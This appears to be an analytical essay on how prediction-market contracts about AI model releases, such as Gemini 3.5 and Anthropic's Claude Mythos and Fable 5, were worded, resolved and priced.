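Yes was the better reading of the Gemini 3.2 rule, because "etc." after 3.4 naturally includes 3.5 and the rule excluded only a new generation. Without the clause on later versions, traders who had correctly predicted the launch date would have lost because Google chose a different number. A trader holding No could have objected that no product was called Gemini 3.2 and that the rule's examples stopped at 3.4. Polymarket's separate contract on Gemini 3.5 would have supported this objection. The rule in Accrue's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* compared the step from Gemini 3 to 3.5 with the one from 2.0 to 2.5, whereas the Gemini 3.2 rule referred to the smaller step from 3 to 3.1.

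The same model also met the wording of the Gemini 3.5 contract, and more directly, because it had the Gemini 3.5 name and was public 12 days before the deadline. The exclusion of additional Gemini 3 models, such as a new Gemini 3 Flash-lite, did not apply to it.

Polymarket's third contract did not specify a version number. It opened on 29 April, according to its market page, and traders bet on when Google would release a new "reasoning flagship". A model counted only if Google presented it as next-generation and focused on reasoning. New Pro, Deep Think and Ultra models qualified, and so did the general release of Gemini 3.1, which the Gemini 3.2 contract excluded. Flash models did not qualify, "even if released under a new Gemini version number".

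This design was likely chosen to avoid two weaknesses of numbered contracts. Nobody outside Google knew the next number, and a cheap model could satisfy the contract without any advance at the top of the range. On 19 May Google gave an unexpected number to a Flash model, which the flagship contract did not count. A 3 June snapshot of ClearMarket's *Will a new Gemini flagship be released by May 22, 2026?* showed the 22 May strike at 0.1%, the 31 May strike at 0.6% and the 30 June strike at 80%. The 30 June figure proved optimistic, since the July strike in Orrery's *Will a new Gemini flagship be released by July 31, 2026?* was still open on 5 July.

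Excluding Gemini 3.5 Flash was reasonable for a contract about Google's best model. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the research group Epoch AI gives the model 155 on its capability index, against 156 for a model that Google had released in February. But the contract also depended on names. If Google had sold the same model as Gemini 3.5 Pro, the contract would very probably have paid Yes.

### Literal and purposive reading

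The dispute in these cases is about how to read a question. A literal reader applies the words as written, while a purposive reader counts the model that best answers what the question was meant to find out.

Reading names literally makes resolution predictable, because traders who disagree about whether a model is a breakthrough can still agree on its name. But it also means that a marketing decision can determine who wins. If OpenAI had given Orion the name that the former employees say it intended, the GPT-5 questions could have resolved in February 2025, 161 days earlier than they did, even though the model would have been the same.

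Defenders of literal reading can reply that the name was informative. By Kahn's account, OpenAI withheld the name "GPT-5" because the model had not improved enough, so the choice reflected the judgement of people who had seen the model up close. This reply is good for GPT-4.5 but weaker in general, because companies also choose names to impress customers and keep up with rivals.

Purposive reading follows the technology more closely but gives more power to whoever settles the question. In Manifold's market on GPT-4.5's price, its creator had to rule on o1, then consider o3, then return to Orion, all while people were trading. Those traders had only play money at stake, but real money was at stake in the dispute over whether Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance counted as "performing". The law firm Steptoe put trading on Kalshi's market alone at more than $47.3 million.

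Someone who favours reading a question by its purpose can reply that literal reading needs judgement too, since somebody had to decide whether "etc." covered Gemini 3.5. Question authors can also limit their own discretion. One Manifold author promised not to bet on the market, and to hold a poll if there was reasonable doubt over whether a release was "GPT-5 with a different name". The poll is a weaker safeguard than the promise not to bet, because traders could vote for the answer that pays them.

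The better solution is to work out a contract's purpose beforehand and write it into the rule, as Polymarket did when it let later point versions satisfy the Gemini 3.2 contract. A literal reading then gives the result most traders had in mind. A platform can also run separate contracts for separate purposes. In the days before Google I/O, traders gave Gemini 3.2 a 91% chance of arriving on 19 May, but a new flagship only a 24% chance of arriving by 22 May. Anyone who compared the two prices could see that traders expected Google to launch a lightweight model.

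## How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026, and how Claude Mythos tested it

Polymarket's release rules grew longer between 2023 and 2026, mainly because the platform added detail about access and what counts as evidence of it.

| Period and example | Wording | Ambiguity it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023: Gemini Ultra | The public must be able to use the model | Whether an announcement or a hand-picked trial is enough |
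| 2024–25: GPT-5, Claude 5 | Open betas and open rolling waitlists count; closed betas and other private access do not | Whether an unfinished version or a queue is public access |
| 2026: Claude Mythos | A public model labelled with its version name on the company's website counts as "publicly announced" | Whether a launch needs a post or press release |
| 2026: Claude Mythos | Labelling errors, placeholder text and names of models the public cannot use do not count | Whether a stray name on a website is a release |

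BetaPoly's *Claude 5 released by…?* has the 2025 wording. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, one of Struct's copies, has the two website clauses.

Under the 2025 GPT-5 rule, a launch without a public announcement would not have counted. The label clause treats the model's name on the company's website as an announcement. Alone, that clause would let a typo on a price list settle a contract, so Polymarket also included a clause requiring that the public be able to use the labeled model. Polymarket did not name an incident that prompted either clause.

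Kalshi's *NEWRELEASE*, a set of general terms for product launches, is stricter about labels. A product doesn't count if the company calls it a "beta", "early access" or a "preview", even if anyone can buy it. GPT-4.5, which launched as a research preview, would have failed this test. The test is easy to apply, but a company could sell a product to millions of people for a year without it counting as released, as long as the label stayed on.

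### From the leak to the June launch

On 26 March 2026 a data leak exposed Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access users. On 7 April it began a limited preview under Project Glasswing, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because people could misuse the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. This access was private, so it did not count as a release on Polymarket or Kalshi.

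Before the public launch, Polymarket widened its test for whether a model counted as Mythos. In an earlier version, a model qualified if it was named "Claude Mythos", or if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the leaked model. By the time of the 9 June contract, whose rule Polymarket Explorer reproduces, a model also qualified if Anthropic officially described it as "Mythos-class" or similar. If Polymarket applied the wider wording to strikes that were already trading, it made a Yes resolution easier to reach after people had bought.

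On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. If a user asks it for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions.

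### Why Polymarket paid and Kalshi did not

Kalshi's wording comes from Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, who quotes it from the exchange's contract pages.

| | Polymarket's 9 June contract | Kalshi's Mythos series |
|---|---|---|
| Which model counts | Its official name includes "Mythos", Anthropic describes it as "Mythos-class", or it is confirmed as the leaked model | "A model called Mythos" |
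| Who must have access | The general public; an open beta or open rolling waitlist is enough | The public, outside a closed beta; an expensive subscription tier is enough |
| Claude Fable 5 | Passes both tests | Public, but has the wrong name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Right name, but only for partners | Right name, but only for partners |
| Outcome | Yes | No on the 15 June strike |

Kalshi's contract required one model to pass both tests, and each of Anthropic's models passed only one. According to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), Polymarket's contract settled Yes because Fable 5 was public and Anthropic's launch post called it "Mythos-class".

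The clause about the leaked model would have been a weaker basis for paying Yes. The leak almost certainly concerned the model that partners received in April as Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an upgrade to that model and sold it for less than half the price. So although Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, it was not clearly the leaked model. Under the earlier version of Polymarket's rule, a No holder would have had a reasonable case.

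The public did get the model under another name, Fable 5, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described the launch that way. Kalshi's result was still more than a technicality, because the new name also marked a real difference. Anthropic had restricted Mythos largely because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public. Polymarket's Yes was therefore the better answer for a forecaster interested in when anyone could use a model this good at ordinary coding, while Kalshi's No was better for one interested in when anyone could use its full hacking abilities.

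Traders seem to have noticed the difference between the rules before the launch. MEXC's *Markets Bet 60% Chance Anthropic Mythos Drops Today* (2026) reports a 60% chance on Polymarket of a release by 9 June, and a 43% chance on Kalshi of a release before 1 July. A public model called Mythos would have satisfied both rules. Kalshi's deadline was three weeks later, so its price should have been at least 60% if traders had thought the rules equivalent. Taken at face value, the two prices imply at least a 17% chance that a model would satisfy Polymarket's rule by 9 June while none satisfied Kalshi's by the end of the month. Some of that gap may reflect different groups of traders.

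### OpenAI as the source for an Anthropic model

Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a copy of the Kalshi contract on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, ends the rule with "Outcome verified from OpenAI." ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) also links to OpenAI's website as the source. Under Kalshi's general terms for model releases, the source is the organisation whose model the contract concerns, which here is Anthropic. Because the same mistake appears on both sites, it probably came from Kalshi's data rather than from either copy. Most likely somebody reused an OpenAI contract and forgot to change the name.

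The mistake probably did not affect settlement, since Anthropic's own posts made clear who could use which model. It could have mattered more for insider trading. Kalshi bans employees of the source from trading, and that ban, read literally, would cover OpenAI's staff but not Anthropic's. A separate ban on anyone with material non-public information would still cover Anthropic employees who knew the launch plans.

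### The June suspension and the "restored" contracts

On 12 June, at 5:21 PM Eastern Time, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for about three days.

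Polymarket still counted Fable 5 as released after the suspension. Orrery recorded the 9 June contract as Yes on 13 June, because the rule required Anthropic to make a qualifying model public by the deadline, not to keep it public afterwards. The 9 June launch also satisfied the contracts with 15 June and 30 June deadlines, although nobody outside Anthropic's permitted circle could use Fable 5 on either date. According to Polymarket Explorer, a later Polymarket contract on the next Mythos-class model states that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

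Kalshi's general terms lead to the same result. A qualifying release brings the contract's expiration forward, and Kalshi ignores later revisions. This is sensible, because traders need to know when a contract is over, and a developer may eventually withdraw any model. A question writer who wants to know whether people kept access could require, for example, seven days of continuous availability, which Fable 5's June launch would not have met.

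Traders who cared about renewed access got separate contracts, which defined it in different ways:

- For Fable 5, Polymarket required public access within the United States. An open beta or waitlist was enough, but private access was not. A return that excluded some customers by nationality would also count, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*
- For Mythos 5, which had never been public, one US partner or client had to regain access. The rule in Polymarket Explorer wrongly dates Mythos 5's release to April, when partners got Mythos Preview. The slip was fairly harmless, since the rule also gave the model's name and the date of its suspension.
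- On the ban itself, Polymarket did not count government permission for selected companies, as Polymarket Explorer's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* specifies.

These differences mattered because access came back in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the government's approval of Mythos 5 for some US organisations to 26 June and the end of the export controls to 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* shows that contract settled Yes. For Fable 5, the 3 July strike jumped by about 75 percentage points in a day to reach 99 cents on 1 July, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*

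Polymarket had a strike for restoration of Fable 5 access "by July 1", while Kalshi had one for "before Jul 1", so the return on 1 July met Polymarket's deadline but missed Kalshi's by a day. Octagon's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026) put Kalshi's strike at 36% on 23 June, with about $155,000 traded. The page's machine-written commentary wrongly dates a restoration to 18 June, although the page elsewhere describes access as still disabled on 23 June.

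Fable 5 also came back on less generous terms. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limits on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Polymarket's rule required public access and did not mention price or allowances, so these terms did not affect whether the model counted as released.

### Why Kalshi's two series parted in September

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported.

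By then Kalshi had two series on Mythos. The older one still required a public model called Mythos. The newer one, on the next Mythos-class model, counted any model in Anthropic's Mythos tier, including those branded "Fable", but excluded Fable 5 because it was already out. That afternoon Kalshi settled the newer series' October and November strikes as Yes based on Fable 5.1, while the older series stayed open.

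The outcomes of the two series differed because the newer one had a wider identity test, which let Fable 5.1 qualify. Hari at one point attributes the whole difference to the clause on who may use the model. That can't be quite right, since both series had the same access clause and Mythos 5.1 failed it in both.

Anthropic invited cyber defenders to apply for Mythos 5.1, but applicants had to pass a review, so the programme was not an open waitlist. Kalshi's allowance for a "high-cost subscription tier" doesn't apply either, because ordinary customers couldn't buy access at any price.

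### What moved Kalshi's prices

In the older Kalshi series, the strike for a release before 1 January 2027 stood at 89% on 3 June, in ClearMarket's snapshot. These were rough estimates from thin trading. The same snapshot has the 1 November strike at 94% and the 1 December strike at 87%, which is incoherent, because any release before November is also a release before December. Still, the fall that followed was far too large to be noise. By mid-June the year-end strike was at 28%, according to Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*

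Two pieces of news in the same week could explain the fall. On 9 June traders learned that Anthropic was using the Mythos name for the restricted model and the Fable name for the public one. On 12 June the government forced both offline, which made any public launch less likely. Comparing one price from before that week with one from after it doesn't show how much each piece of news contributed.

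The structure of the bet makes this easier to see. A rule that requires a launch, public access and a particular name has a chance of Yes equal to

P(launch) × P(public access, given a launch) × P(required name, given both).

Suppose that before the June news a forecaster gave 85% to a launch by the deadline, 90% to public access if there was a launch, and 60% to the name Mythos if both happened. The chance of Yes would be 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 46%. These numbers are illustrative, though the 60% has some basis. In April, traders gave 59% in Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?*, which required a public release under that name.

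If the forecaster then learned about the Fable name and cut the naming term to 25%, the answer would fall to about 19%. If the forecaster instead knew only about the government's order and cut the access term to 50%, it would fall to about 26%. Somebody who saw only the final price could not tell which piece of news had caused the steep drop, since either could do so alone. Under a rule that accepted any name, the original figures would give 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77%.

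Later prices suggest that the wording mattered a good deal. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, but the year-end strike last traded at 17 cents on 12 August. If the order had been the main cause of the fall, the price should have recovered at least partly. Fear of another order and the closer deadline might explain some of the remaining discount. After the September launch, buyers offered 15 cents and sellers asked 24. Hari reached a similar figure, about 21%, by multiplying an 85% chance of a launch by a 25% chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name.

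The formula covers a single launch, but a company may have several before a deadline. If two launches were certain and each had an independent 22.5% chance of being public and called Mythos (0.90 × 0.25), the chance of at least one success would be about 40%. But launches by one company are rarely independent. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to approved users, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that version is also only for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Each restricted Mythos launch is a reason to lower the naming term for the next launch, so extra launches add much less to the chance of Yes than the independent calculation implies.
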